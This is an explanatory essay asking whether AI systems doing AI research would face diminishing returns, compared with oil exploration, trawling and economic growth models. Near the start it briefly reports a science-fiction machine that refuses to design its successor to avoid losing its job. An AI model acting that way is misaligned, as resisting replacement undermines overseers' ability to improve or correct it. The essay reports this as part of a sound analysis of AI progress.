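# Would automated AI research hit diminishing returns, as oil exploration did?

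## The self-improvement argument and the comparison with oil

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. The leading AI companies already run a modest version of this loop by using their own best models to develop the next ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers and policy experts. Some forecasters expect the loop to end in an intelligence explosion, in which each round of improvement comes faster than the last. Sceptics reply that improvements to AI will get harder to find, as discoveries in other fields have, and that the loop will slow down however good AI systems become at research. Oil exploration offers a concrete comparison, because geologists' instruments kept improving for decades while the fields they discovered kept getting smaller.

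Some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback loop in which a model's abilities help build the next model, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential (METR, 2026). The wider sense is more useful for the comparison with oil because it leaves open whether the loop speeds up.

### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought people would never need to invent anything again,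 provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

"Unquestionably" is too strong. If a machine designs better than people do, it can take the next step. It doesn't follow that the step after that will be as easy, or that the tenth will be possible at all. For each round to come faster than the last, improvements must not get harder faster than the improver gets better. Good's conclusion depends on this premise, and he neither states it nor defends it. He comes closest in a remark about money: if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, then for twice the cost they could probably build an ultraintelligent one. That is a guess about one stretch of the climb. An obstacle he does take up comes from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. (Good's answer is that the machine could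 improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment.)

### The objection from oil

An oil company can track its success in a region by its yield per effort, which is how much it finds for each unit of search, such as barrels per metre drilled. Better instruments raise this yield, but a given search finds less once earlier searchers have taken the easiest or largest finds, an effect called depletion. The equivalent measure for a field of research is research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the research effort that produced it.

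With those terms the objection runs like this:

1. A region holds a limited number of oil fields of very unequal size, and drillers tend to hit the big ones early.
2. Every large find leaves a poorer region behind it, so the same search turns up less.
3. Better instruments help a company find what remains, but they put no oil back in the ground.
4. Geologists' instruments improved for decades, and the new fields shrank all the same.
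5. AI research is also a search, through possible improvements to AI, and researchers tend to come upon the large and easy ones early.
6. An AI system that does research is a better instrument for that search. It will find smaller and smaller improvements, and the loop will slow.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Fields can shrink while exploration becomes more productive. For example, a company that finds fields half as large with a quarter of the drilling has doubled its yield per unit of effort. Where yield did fall, faster improvement in the instruments might have kept it up. The same reasoning applies to AI, but the outcome depends on how fast discoveries get harder and how fast the tools for making them improve, and we can't infer either rate for AI from oil data. The fifth step also assumes that there is a fixed stock of useful ideas, as there is of oil fields, but some ideas open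 areas that nobody could search before.

### Diminishing returns without the oil

Two critics of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have made the general point about diminishing returns without using oil as an example. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing a pond without putting anything back. The gullible fish in the shallows go first, and the wait between catches grows from minutes to days or weeks. Thorstad thinks nearly all research behaves this way past a certain point. He cites farming, where developed countries raised their real spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 percent.

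Thorstad allows that human research slows partly because the mass of knowledge keeps growing, and that AI researchers might handle this better. But he holds that "fishing-out is a feature of problems, not agents", meaning that the easy discoveries have already been made and AI researchers would also be left with the harder ones.

He also examines two attempts to supply the premise that Good left out. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As support, Chalmers argued that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet could design a computer when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Nick Bostrom, in his 2014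 book on superintelligence, modelled the growth of intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He took the steady doubling of chip performance as a model for recalcitrance that falls as machines improve. Thorstad answers that chip makers kept up the doubling only by raising their research effort steeply, which suggests that recalcitrance rises instead.

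Steve Newman, who now chairs a non-profit institute on AI, is more tentative in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*. He argues that each further improvement will probably take more effort, so that the loop "might converge rather than diverge". His best example is chip design, which relies on demanding software. Better chips run that software faster, yet this has not led to runaway progress. He also imagines a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in research that makes the process 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes over 16 years to pay for itself. The gain is real but far too small to fund another round of research. Newman doesn't claim to know that AI will follow the same pattern, and he says a rapid acceleration is conceivable.

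### The growth equation

Economists have a compact way of writing down the race between the searcher and the search. Charles Jones introduced the model in 1995 for economic growth in general, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, developers can reach the same level of ability with half the compute, which is the computing power that they use to train, test or run AI models. Let R stand for research effort. Then

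growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Usually λ is lower, because people duplicate one another's work. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on AI agents, predicts that loss and repetition will also increase as a company puts more agents on a problem. The exponent β (beta) measures depletion. If research effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

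If R stays constant, growth slows for any β above zero. Research usually works this way, and industries from farming to semiconductors have kept growth steady only by adding more and more effort.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A does. Putting A in place of R turns the right-hand side into A^(λ−β), apart from the constant. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is to say if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns parameter: how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Below 1, growth slows. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady exponential rate. (In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity,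 1 + λ − β. His numbers are not comparable, although the threshold of 1 marks the same condition.)

If λ = 1 and r = 1.2, then β is about 0.83, and each doubling of efficiency requires about 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next one takes 1.78/2, or about 0.89, times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes a little under eleven months and the tenth about four. Because the times keep shrinking by the same factor, their sum is finite, and infinitely many doublings would take about nine years in total.

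With r = 0.7, β is about 1.43, so each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research as the last. With only twice as many researchers to do it, it takes about 1.35 times as long.

| r (with λ = 1) | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | about 53 years |
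| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | about 6.3 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row of the table, including the one where growth is explosive. Thorstad warns that even a small rate of decline in research productivity becomes very large when compounded over many cycles. This is true at r = 1.2, where the eleventh doubling needs some 320 times as much research as the first. But by then there are 1,024 times as many researchers, so the doubling takes less time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also observes that further improvements can need more work while progress accelerates in calendar time.

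Thorstad himself notes that several models of explosive growth assume that research productivity falls, so the two camps disagree about how fast it falls. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), use evidence on past software progress to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues, in a rough calibration, put the ratio at about 1, the threshold for this to happen. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an "explosion" and a "fizzle" appeared as two versions of one model, which differed in how much progress a given amount of research input produced. The participants reached no consensus on which to expect.

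### What the equation leaves out

No real process would run through infinitely many doublings in nine years. Software on a given set of chips can become only so efficient, and training data may run short before that limit is reached. Designing, training and testing a new model also takes time. Ord shows that if this cycle cannot drop below some minimum length, efficiency never becomes infinite by a fixed date, however much each cycle adds. He thinks it plausible that growth would speed up for a time, settle into a fast exponential and then flatten out. The slow series at r = 0.7 would reach the same limits, only much later. Thorstad recalls a famous model of world population from 1960, when growth was accelerating. The model fitted past data quite well, but its curve became infinite in 2026.

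A distant enough ceiling would still leave room for a great deal of growth, and ten doublings already make a thousandfold gain. The distance to the ceiling therefore matters as much as r does, and Davidson and Houlden treat it as a separate quantity in their model of how large an explosion might be.

The assumption that R keeps pace with A is shakier, because it holds only if AI takes over every part of the research. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Experiments are an obvious candidate for the part that cannot speed up, because they need compute and the scenario holds compute fixed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the feedback into links, from efficiency to capability and from capability to research effort, and multiply the strengths of these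 links together with r, so one weak link can stop the acceleration even when r is above 1.

The equation also errs in the other direction, because it includes the number of AI researchers but not any increase in their intelligence. Ord regards it as something like a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Where oil fits

Most terms in the equation have a counterpart in oil exploration. An oil field corresponds to an idea for improving AI, drilling to research effort, and seismic surveys and other instruments to the capability of the AI that does the research. The poorer ground left after the big finds corresponds to β.

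Oil is easier to measure than progress in AI, which can look fast or slow depending on the scale. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. Ord replies to claims of this sort that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the same results are linear on one scale and exponential on the other. Defining A as efficiency avoids most of this problem but leaves intelligence itself unmeasured.

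An idea about AI can improve the system that looks for the next idea, whereas finding an oil field does not improve the next seismic survey. If the idea doubles the efficiency of the software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

*Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, denies that self-improvement makes AI special. Almost every science builds tools that speed up its own work, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, and many sell products and reinvest the profits. According to the essay, all of them have reached diminishing returns anyway, so it puts the chance of runaway self-improvement far below one in ten thousand. The history of science doesn't justify that much confidence, because its feedback loops have been partial. A microscope improves one part of a biologist's work but doesn't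 increase the number of biologists. This history is fair evidence that depletion tends to outweigh partial loops, but it is little evidence about a loop that multiplies the researchers themselves.

Oil exploration also has a partial feedback loop. Companies spend profits from one field on drilling for the next, and fuel from old wells powers new rigs. To match the AI case, doubling the oil found would have to double the search effort soon afterwards. But much of the money goes to owners, taxes and running costs, a large new supply tends to lower the price, and companies drill the extra wells in poorer ground. AI companies also reinvest revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues include this in their fuller model, where revenue pays for more chips and data. In oil, reinvestment is nearly the only feedback, so the oil record gives a fairly clean comparison between the effects of depletion and better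 instruments.

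## Oil discovery: better instruments and smaller fields

The first oil prospectors needed no instruments, because in some places oil seeps out of the ground, and these seeps led them to some of the richest oil regions on Earth. In 1859, Edwin Drake drilled his Pennsylvania well beside a stream already called Oil Creek and struck oil about 21 metres down. Seeps also drew British prospectors to the Zagros mountains of Persia. In *Statistics of Petroleum Exploration in the World Outside the United States*, Attanasi and Freeman (2019) date the first discovery in the Zagros region to 1905 and put the recoverable oil in all discoveries there up to 2015 at 175 billion barrels. Among oil provinces outside the United States and Canada, only the neighbouring Mesopotamian basin has more.

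By 1900 geologists also knew that oil tends to collect under arches in layered rock. They mapped the arches they could see at the surface, but soil and younger sediment hid the rest.

### What each instrument let geologists see

The seismic reflection survey, which American geophysicists developed in the 1920s, revealed arches that left no trace at the surface. A crew sets off an explosive charge in a shallow hole. The sound travels down, and some of it bounces off each boundary between rock layers and returns to a line of detectors on the ground. Echoes from deeper boundaries arrive later, so a series of shots gives a rough cross-section of the rock. Oil companies widely adopted the method in the 1930s.

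That was also the peak decade for discoveries in the United States, if we credit all the oil in a field to the year of its first successful well. Reflection surveys explain only part of the peak. The biggest find, the East Texas field of 1930, was made by Columbus Joiner, an elderly promoter who had unsound geological advice and no seismic survey. The field covered more than 500 square kilometres, so somebody was likely to hit it sooner or later. But according to *Exploration history and random drilling models* (1976), American drillers' success per unit of search effort declined exponentially from 1929 onwards, which covers almost the whole period in which companies used reflection surveys.

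In the 1960s crews began to record the echoes digitally. Computers could then combine many recordings of the same point underground, which strengthened faint echoes and cancelled noise. Some gas reservoirs showed up directly, as unusually bright reflections. But these surveys still produced separate vertical slices, and geologists had to guess at the rock in between. A 3-D survey uses a closely spaced grid of shots and detectors to image the whole block of rock. Companies widely adopted 3-D surveys in the 1980s and 1990s.

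According to a Hart Energy trade column from about 2002, the industry's exploration success rate had risen to nearly 35 percent from a traditional 10 to 12 percent, though the column gives no source for the figures. In *Changing Productivity in U.S. Petroleum Exploration and Development* (1998), Douglas Bohi credits 3-D surveys, horizontal drilling and deepwater drilling with greatly reducing the cost of finding and developing American oil and gas over the previous ten years.

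Sharper images helped companies avoid dry holes, but the large volumes came mostly from places where new equipment let companies drill for the first time. Outside the United States and Canada, the offshore share of wildcat wells (exploratory wells away from any known field) rose from 5 percent in 1965 to 29 percent in 2015, according to Attanasi and Freeman. From 2006 to 2015, offshore fields accounted for 71 percent of the oil discovered, and the average offshore discovery was seven times as large as the average onshore one.

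Off Brazil the obstacle was salt as well as water. Thick salt distorts seismic echoes, and for decades companies could not make out the rock beneath it. Shenga, in *The shrinking discovery curve* (2025), describes how better imaging, together with advances in drilling and subsea engineering, opened up this rock after the Brazilian company Petrobras discovered the Tupi field in 2006. In 2015 ExxonMobil made the first of more than 30 discoveries off Guyana, which together hold about 13 billion barrels of oil equivalent. (This unit converts natural gas into the amount of oil with the same energy.)

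### World discoveries since the 1960s

Even with the discoveries in Brazil and Guyana, companies worldwide now find much less oil and gas than they once did. In *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that companies discovered just under 60 percent of the world's recoverable conventional oil and gas (the kind that flows freely to a well, which excludes shale) between 1960 and 1980. In the 2020s they have found about 9 billion barrels of oil equivalent a year, roughly 60 percent less than in the 2010s and 90 percent less than at the 1960s peak, which implies about 90 billion a year at that peak. The average discovery shrank from around 150 million barrels of oil equivalent in the 1970s to around 40 million since 2010.

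Three estimates of the volume of oil and gas discovered in 2025 differ widely, but all are far below 1960s levels. The consultancy Rystad puts it at 5.4 billion barrels of oil equivalent, which the American Association of Petroleum Geologists reports as the fourth consecutive yearly decline. Wood Mackenzie's *Oil and gas exploration* gives around 11 billion, of which it classes 6.3 billion as currently commercial. S&P Global had counted more than 8.2 billion by early December. Some of the gap probably comes from how each firm treats finds that may never be developed, and some operators had not yet published the size of their discoveries.

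Recent discoveries also tend to be underestimated, because companies often raise their estimate of a field's size as they develop it. This exaggerates the decline since earlier decades, but it could hardly account for a tenfold fall.

The amount of oil discovered each year depends on how hard companies search, so it can fall without any depletion. The IEA attributes the low volumes of the 2020s to reduced spending on exploration, as companies favoured quick returns. Shenga puts peak exploration spending at around $115 billion, in 2013, and recent spending at $50 to $60 billion a year. Over roughly the same period, discoveries fell from more than 20 billion barrels of oil equivalent a year to an average of slightly over 8 billion since 2020, and to about 5.5 billion a year from 2023 to September 2025. Spending therefore fell by about half and discoveries by 60 to 70 percent. Discoveries per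 dollar fell by perhaps a sixth using the average since 2020, and by perhaps two-fifths using the average since 2023. The comparison is rough, since the $115 billion is from a single peak year, but it suggests that reduced effort explains much of the latest decline.

Geologists compare results with effort by plotting total oil found against wells drilled, on a graph called a creaming curve. The curve climbs steeply while drillers are finding the large fields and flattens as fewer of these remain to be found. It can steepen again when companies open a new area. Flowers's *Conventional exploration* describes such a curve for the whole world outside the mainland United States up to 2016. In the 1960s and 1970s, as offshore equipment opened many new basins, each well added 50 to 60 million barrels of oil equivalent on average. Since 1980 the average has been 24 million, and from 2010 to 2016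 it was 21 million.

The yield per well fell by more than half and then stayed fairly level for over three decades. During those decades companies were adopting 3-D surveys and moving into deep water, which together seem to have roughly offset the effect of depletion on yield per well. But this measure overstates the gains, because a deepwater well can cost many times as much as a well on land, and more than half of what companies have found since 2000 is gas.

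Oil alone shows a steeper fall. The US Geological Survey's *Statistics of Petroleum Exploration in the Caribbean, Latin America, Western Europe* (1993) covers the noncommunist world outside North America, plus Mexico. In that area, the oil found per wildcat well fell from over 50 million barrels in the early 1950s to 7 million in the early 1980s. By then, companies had used reflection surveys for half a century and digital recording for nearly two decades.

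### How success rates rose while volumes fell

A company's success rate is the share of its exploratory wells that find oil or gas. The volume it discovers is the number of wells multiplied by the success rate and by the average size of a find. If finds shrink fast enough, the volume falls even if every well finds oil or gas.

If the success rate tripled everywhere, as the Hart Energy column has it, while the average discovery shrank from 150 to 40 million barrels of oil equivalent, the yield per well would have fallen by 20 percent. The two figures come from different sources and cover different places, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that smaller finds can cancel out a large improvement in the success rate.

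Companies can also raise their success rate by choosing safer prospects. Flowers describes how explorers drilled fewer wells after 2014 and took less risk with each. The IEA finds that the time from exploration licence to discovery grew from four or five years to nearly seven for projects that started production after 2020, partly because companies now do more work before they drill. Some of the improvement in success per well therefore comes from extra effort that a count of wells leaves out.

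Success rates have not risen steadily either. *Oil & Gas Journal's U.S. Wildcat Success Rate Figures 1946-88 Reveal Disturbing Trend* reports that the success rate for American wildcats fell from 19 to 14 percent in the 1980s, even though drilling had dropped by more than half and the technology was still improving. One would expect companies that drill fewer wells to keep their best prospects and succeed more often. AAPG reports that, in Rystad's worldwide figures, the commercial success rate fell from 41 percent in 2023 to 27 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025.

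### Hubbert's forecast and American yield per effort

The United States has the longest record of heavy drilling, and the best-known forecast of oil depletion was made about it. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956), M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, reasoned that yearly oil production must start at zero, rise, and eventually return to zero. The area under a graph of yearly production is the total ever produced, which cannot exceed the recoverable amount. Hubbert took two estimates of that amount for the United States, 150 billion and 200 billion barrels, and drew a bell-shaped curve for each. The smaller curve peaked in about 1965 and the larger in about 1970.

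American production did peak in 1970, at about 3.5 billion barrels a year. Hubbert's higher estimate of total recoverable oil had given the right date, but the actual peak was about 17 percent above his curve. He had given two dates, so getting one right is only modest evidence for his method. Texas regulators also restricted output for most of those years, so production depended on policy as well as geology. The method's deeper weakness is that Hubbert had to assume the total in advance, while new technology can increase the amount of recoverable oil, as it did when American production later rose again.

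Production can hold up for years after discoveries fall, because companies are still pumping from old fields. Charles Hall and Cutler Cleveland therefore measured yield per effort in *Petroleum Drilling and Production in the United States* (*Science*, 1981). They divided the oil and gas that companies found each year by the feet they drilled, using American records from about three decades after the Second World War. They then fitted a formula with one part for the passage of time and one for the amount of drilling in that year.

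The yield per foot drilled fell by about 2 percent a year, which compounds to about 45 percent over thirty years. It was also lower in years of heavy drilling. In a boom, companies drill prospects they would otherwise leave alone, so a sharp fall in yield need not mean that the ground has suddenly become poorer.

The 2 percent annual decline in yield is a net rate. Geologists' instruments improved throughout those decades, so depletion alone must have lowered the yield faster than that, and the better instruments offset only part of the loss. To keep the yield level, the instruments would have had to improve about 2 percentage points a year faster. That isn't an enormous shortfall, and the data don't show that it was bound to last.

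Hall and Cleveland compared the energy that companies spent on drilling and extraction with the energy in the petroleum they obtained, and assumed that both trends would continue. They projected that drilling for American petroleum would stop yielding any net energy by about 2000 if companies drilled heavily, or 2004 if they drilled little. American oil was still a net source of energy after both dates, so trends that had described thirty years well predicted the next twenty-five poorly.

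### Why drillers find the largest fields first

In 1958 J. J. Arps and T. G. Roberts published a model of exploration that explains much of this record with very little geology. Suppose a basin has area B and contains a field of area a. A driller who picks a spot at random has a chance of a/B of hitting the field. A driller who knows some geology does better by a factor C, the search efficiency. After w wells, the expected share of fields of that size that drillers have found is

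share found = 1 − exp(−C × a × w / B)

The exponential term is very close to the chance that every well so far has missed a given field. The field's area is in the exponent, so if one field covers twenty times the area of another, the next well is about twenty times as likely to hit the larger one. Drillers therefore tend to find the large fields early, even with no idea where those fields are.

An invented basin of 10,000 square kilometres has ten large fields, each covering 100 square kilometres and holding 500 million barrels, and 200 small fields, each covering 5 square kilometres and holding 10 million barrels. The total is 7,000 million barrels. Let C be 2, so that geology makes the drillers twice as good as chance at finding fields.

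For the large fields, the exponent after 100 wells is 2 × 100 × 100 / 10,000, or 2. The drillers therefore find 1 − exp(−2), or about 86 percent, of these fields. That is between eight and nine of the ten, with 4,320 million barrels. For the small fields the exponent is only 0.1, so the drillers find less than 10 percent of them, or 19 fields with 190 million barrels. In total, the first 100 wells find about 4,510 million barrels.

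The next 100 wells find about 760 million barrels, because most of the large fields have already been found and the small ones are hard to hit and hold little oil.

If the drillers get a much better instrument after the first 100 wells, so that C doubles to 4, the second hundred wells find about 990 million barrels. This is 30 percent more than they would have found with the old instrument, but 78 percent less than the first hundred found. The number of discoveries still rises, from about 28 in the first hundred wells to about 34 in the second, while their average size falls from 163 million barrels to 29 million. A company that looked only at its success rate would think that exploration was improving.

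The table also includes a random search and a search that has the better instrument from the beginning.

| Search efficiency | First 100 wells (million barrels) | Next 100 wells (million barrels) | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 (random drilling) | 3,260 | 1,260 | 61% |
| C = 2 | 4,510 | 760 | 83% |
| C = 4 | 5,270 | 390 | 93% |
| C = 2, then C = 4 | 4,510 | 990 | 78% |

Drillers who have the better instrument from the start find the large fields sooner, so their yield falls more steeply. Attanasi and Freeman write that in real basins, too, any improvement on random drilling speeds up both the discovery of the largest fields and the decline that follows. In the formula, the efficiency C and the number of wells w appear only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. A hundred wells with C at 4 find 5,270 million barrels, the same as two hundred wells with C at 2. AAPG reports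 that industry leaders expect AI to cut the time between acquiring acreage and making a discovery from four to six years to two or three. In a fixed basin, drillers would then reach the small fields sooner too.

The amount of oil left also limits what better instruments can find. After the first hundred wells, only about 2,490 million barrels remain in the invented basin, so even a perfect search could not repeat the first result. C would have to rise about twentyfold for the second hundred wells to find even half as much as the first hundred.

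If the drillers instead take their old instrument to an untouched basin of the same kind, the next hundred wells again find 4,510 million barrels. This is why the offshore fields of Brazil and Guyana added more to discoveries than sharper images of old basins could have. BP's Bumerangue discovery, made off Brazil in 2025, holds an estimated 8 billion barrels in place, only part of which BP will be able to recover. AAPG describes it as BP's largest find in 25 years.

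Arps and Roberts chose the search efficiency and the boundary of the basin by expert judgment. In *Petroleum-Resource Appraisal and Discovery Rate Forecasting in Partially Explored Regions* (1980), Drew, Schuenemeyer and colleagues estimated both from the Denver basin's drilling record, with a separate efficiency for each field size. Using only data from before 1956, their model accurately predicted how many fields of each size drillers would find between 1956 and 1974. A successful forecast is better evidence for a model than a good fit to past data. But the Denver basin was a convenient test because it had one main oil-bearing interval and a well-documented history.

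Even there, the size of the basin changed, because Drew and colleagues counted only the area in which companies were willing to drill. This area grew quickly until 1957 and then hardly at all for a decade. It began to grow again after the Union Pacific Railroad opened about 4,400 square miles of almost unexplored land in 1969. The model cannot predict such an event, because it only describes what happens inside a boundary that someone has to set.

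The boundary has mattered less for the world's oil than one might expect, because large provinces differ in how much oil they hold as much as the fields within them do. Outside the United States and Canada, Attanasi and Freeman find that the ten richest provinces hold 67 percent of the oil discovered up to 2015, and that provinces with a first discovery before 1941 hold 59 percent. The area that companies had begun to explore by 1970 makes up only 35 percent of the total explored area but contains 70 percent of the oil. Companies kept finding new provinces, but most held less oil than the old ones, with a few large exceptions.

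Access and cost mattered as well as chance. Companies first explored the provinces they could reach legally and with the equipment of the time. They also had good reason to look for large fields first, because these cost less per barrel to find, develop and connect to a market.

### The same pattern in British trawling

Fishing shows a similar pattern. *The effects of 118 years of industrial fishing* (Thurstan, Brockington and Roberts, 2010) compiles yearly landings of bottom-living fish, such as cod and haddock, in England and Wales from 1889 to 2007. It divides each year's landings by the trawler fleet's fishing power, measured in 1880s sailing trawlers, so a modern boat with a strong engine and electronic fish-finding gear counts as many old ones. Landings per unit of fishing power fell by 94 percent, or seventeenfold. New grounds in the Arctic and off West Africa raised the figure between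 the wars and kept it up until the late 1950s, much as deep water did for oil, but it collapsed once the fleet had fully exploited them. The fleet's power kept growing until 1972, years after landings had begun to fall. Catch limits distort the figures from the 1980s onwards, but most of the decline had already happened. Because the measure adjusts for better boats, the 94 percent fall is closer to a measure of depletion alone than any figure for barrels per well, which includes the effect of better instruments.

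Fish also breed, unlike oil. A fleet that takes no more each year than the stock replaces can go on fishing indefinitely, and if the boats stay in port, the catch per boat recovers. North Sea crews saw this after both world wars, when the fighting had kept most trawlers away. An oil company that stops drilling for ten years returns to the same fields it left. Better equipment can also help a fleet catch the breeding stock, which leaves fewer fish for later, while a better seismic survey destroys no oil. Thorstad's pond, which nobody restocks, is closer to an oil basin than to the North Sea.

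## The Gulf of Mexico and shale: when technology overtook depletion

In the early 1980s, some people in the oil industry called the Gulf of Mexico the Dead Sea. Companies had been producing oil there since the 1940s and had used up the most accessible fields, so they were moving to smaller fields and deeper water. The economist Margaret Walls forecast a steady decline in production up to 2000, using a model based on data from 1970 to 1988. Instead, production in 2000 was about two-thirds higher than in 1988.

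*Technological change and depletion in offshore oil and gas* (Managi, Opaluch and colleagues, 2004) describes this failed forecast and tries to explain why the Gulf recovered. It uses records of 933 fields from 1947 to 1998, including nearly 29,000 producing wells.

### How to tell technology from depletion

A field that opened in 1990 had better equipment than one that opened in 1960, but usually worse geology. Output per well shows only the combined effect. To separate the two, Managi and colleagues first compared fields after the same number of years in operation, for example one that opened in 1970 with one that opened in 1980. A field's output rises for some years, peaks and then declines slowly, so without this step a field near its peak would look better than an old one even if technology hadn't changed.

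They then identified the fields that produced the most oil and gas from a given amount of drilling and number of platforms. By tracking these fields and how far the others lagged behind them, they could calculate changes in total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined.

They made this calculation twice. The first time, they ignored geology and got net productivity, the combined result of better technology and poorer fields. The second time, they adjusted for each field's size, water depth and porosity (the share of the rock that is empty space), and for how much oil and gas had already been extracted from the Gulf. This gave gross productivity, an estimate of what technology would have achieved if the geology had stayed the same. Dividing net by gross productivity gives the effect of depletion.

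As an invented example, suppose that a later field yields 10 percent more than an earlier one from the same inputs, but 60 percent more than an early field with equally difficult geology would have yielded. Technology has then multiplied productivity by 1.6, and depletion has multiplied it by 1.1/1.6, or about 0.69. The method can correct only for the geology it measures, so if later fields were worse in unmeasured ways, it understates both depletion and the technology that overcame it. Porosity was a weak point, because Managi and colleagues had complete figures for only 390 of the fields and had to estimate the rest.

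### Four decades in the Gulf

| Period | Change in net productivity | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1970 | −17% | −0.8% |
| 1970 to about 1982 | +2.5% | +0.2% |
| After about 1982 | +33% | +2.1% |

Depletion outpaced technology for more than twenty years, the two roughly offset each other for another twelve, and then technology outpaced depletion, even though the fields kept getting worse. By the end of the data, net productivity was about a tenth higher than at the beginning. A swing of about 3 percentage points a year was enough to turn falling productivity into rapid growth. Hall and Cleveland found a smaller shortfall in American drilling, about 2 percentage points a year.

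Most of these figures describe oil production from fields that companies had already found. A companion paper on exploration, *Technological change and petroleum exploration in the Gulf of Mexico* (Managi, Opaluch and colleagues, 2005), finds a similar pattern: depletion dominated for the first two decades, but technology offset it over the full fifty years.

Managi and colleagues found that the spread of existing methods to more fields contributed about twice as much to the improvement as specific inventions did, and so did "learning by doing". They counted new technologies as trade journals first reported them and weighted each by its importance in an industry survey. The estimate for "learning by doing" deserves some caution, since it covers whatever progress could not be attributed to the listed inventions.

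Some of the gain also came from moving into deep water. Drilling there was harder, but deep water held larger fields, and some of them produced faster than any earlier field in the Gulf. By late 1999 the fields under more than 1,000 feet of water were producing more oil than all the shallower ones combined. In terms of the previous section's invented basin, the companies had improved their instruments and moved to a new basin at the same time.

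The fresh basin then began to deplete as well. *Econometric Modeling of Deepwater Petroleum Exploration and Development Operations* finds that deepwater discoveries (2009) in the Gulf became smaller between 1983 and 2005. Managi and colleagues had warned that productivity might drop quickly once companies had used up the large deepwater fields. Output, at least, has held up. The Gulf produced 1.9 million barrels a day in 2025, after five new projects started, according to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026). (EIA is the US Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office.)

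An analyst in 1970 would have had 23 years of data showing that the Gulf was getting less productive, and could reasonably have expected the decline to continue. In any search, a long decline in yield shows that tools have so far improved too slowly to offset depletion. It is much weaker evidence about the next twenty years, because the tools may improve at a different rate. An analyst in 1998 who expected the recent gains to continue indefinitely would have had equally weak evidence.

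### What finding costs would have been without new technology

In *Technological Change, Depletion and the U.S. Petroleum Industry*, Cuddington and Moss (1998) studied the question for the United States as a whole. They asked how much it would have cost companies to find the same oil and gas if technology had stopped improving. A later version of the paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2001.

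This is hard to estimate because technology and depletion both build up over time. If both rise smoothly, a statistical model can't separate their effects on costs, and the economist John Livernois had concluded in 1988 that only their net effect could be measured. A better measure of technology therefore had to do more than follow a smooth trend. Research spending was a poor candidate, since much research produces nothing usable and some oil equipment comes from other industries. Patents had similar problems. Cuddington and Moss instead counted technologies, entering each one in the year it came into general use. Their list for 1947 to 1990 has 205 entries, which arrived in bursts that peaked in 1955, the early 1970s and the mid-1980s.

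Every entry counts the same, so a 3-D seismic survey adds no more to the total than a modest improvement in drilling. Managi and colleagues later introduced their weights to address this.

In the model, the average cost of finding oil or gas depends on the number of technologies in use, how much companies find that year, and how much they found in all earlier years, which represents depletion. Cuddington and Moss fitted the model to data from 1967 to 1990, then held the technology count at its 1973 level and kept discoveries at their actual values.

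| Average yearly change in finding cost, after inflation | Actual | Model with new technology | Model with no new technology after 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas, 1970–1989 | +2.3% | +2.7% | +22.1% |
| Crude oil, 1969–1988 | +0.7% | −0.4% | +0.7% |

Over 19 years, a yearly rise of 2.3 percent makes gas about one and a half times as expensive to find, while a rise of 22.1 percent makes it about 44 times as expensive. No company would have kept exploring at that cost. Cuddington and Moss recognise that companies might have found quite different amounts without new technology, so the 44-fold increase is best read as a rough measure of how much harder the search had become. Calculating it also means applying the equation to costs far above any in the data.

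For oil, new technology lowers the yearly change in cost by only about 1.1 percentage points, and the estimate is not statistically significant. The actual cost rose at the same rate as in the simulation without new technology. The paper is therefore good evidence that technology held back the cost of finding gas, but weak evidence that it did the same for oil.

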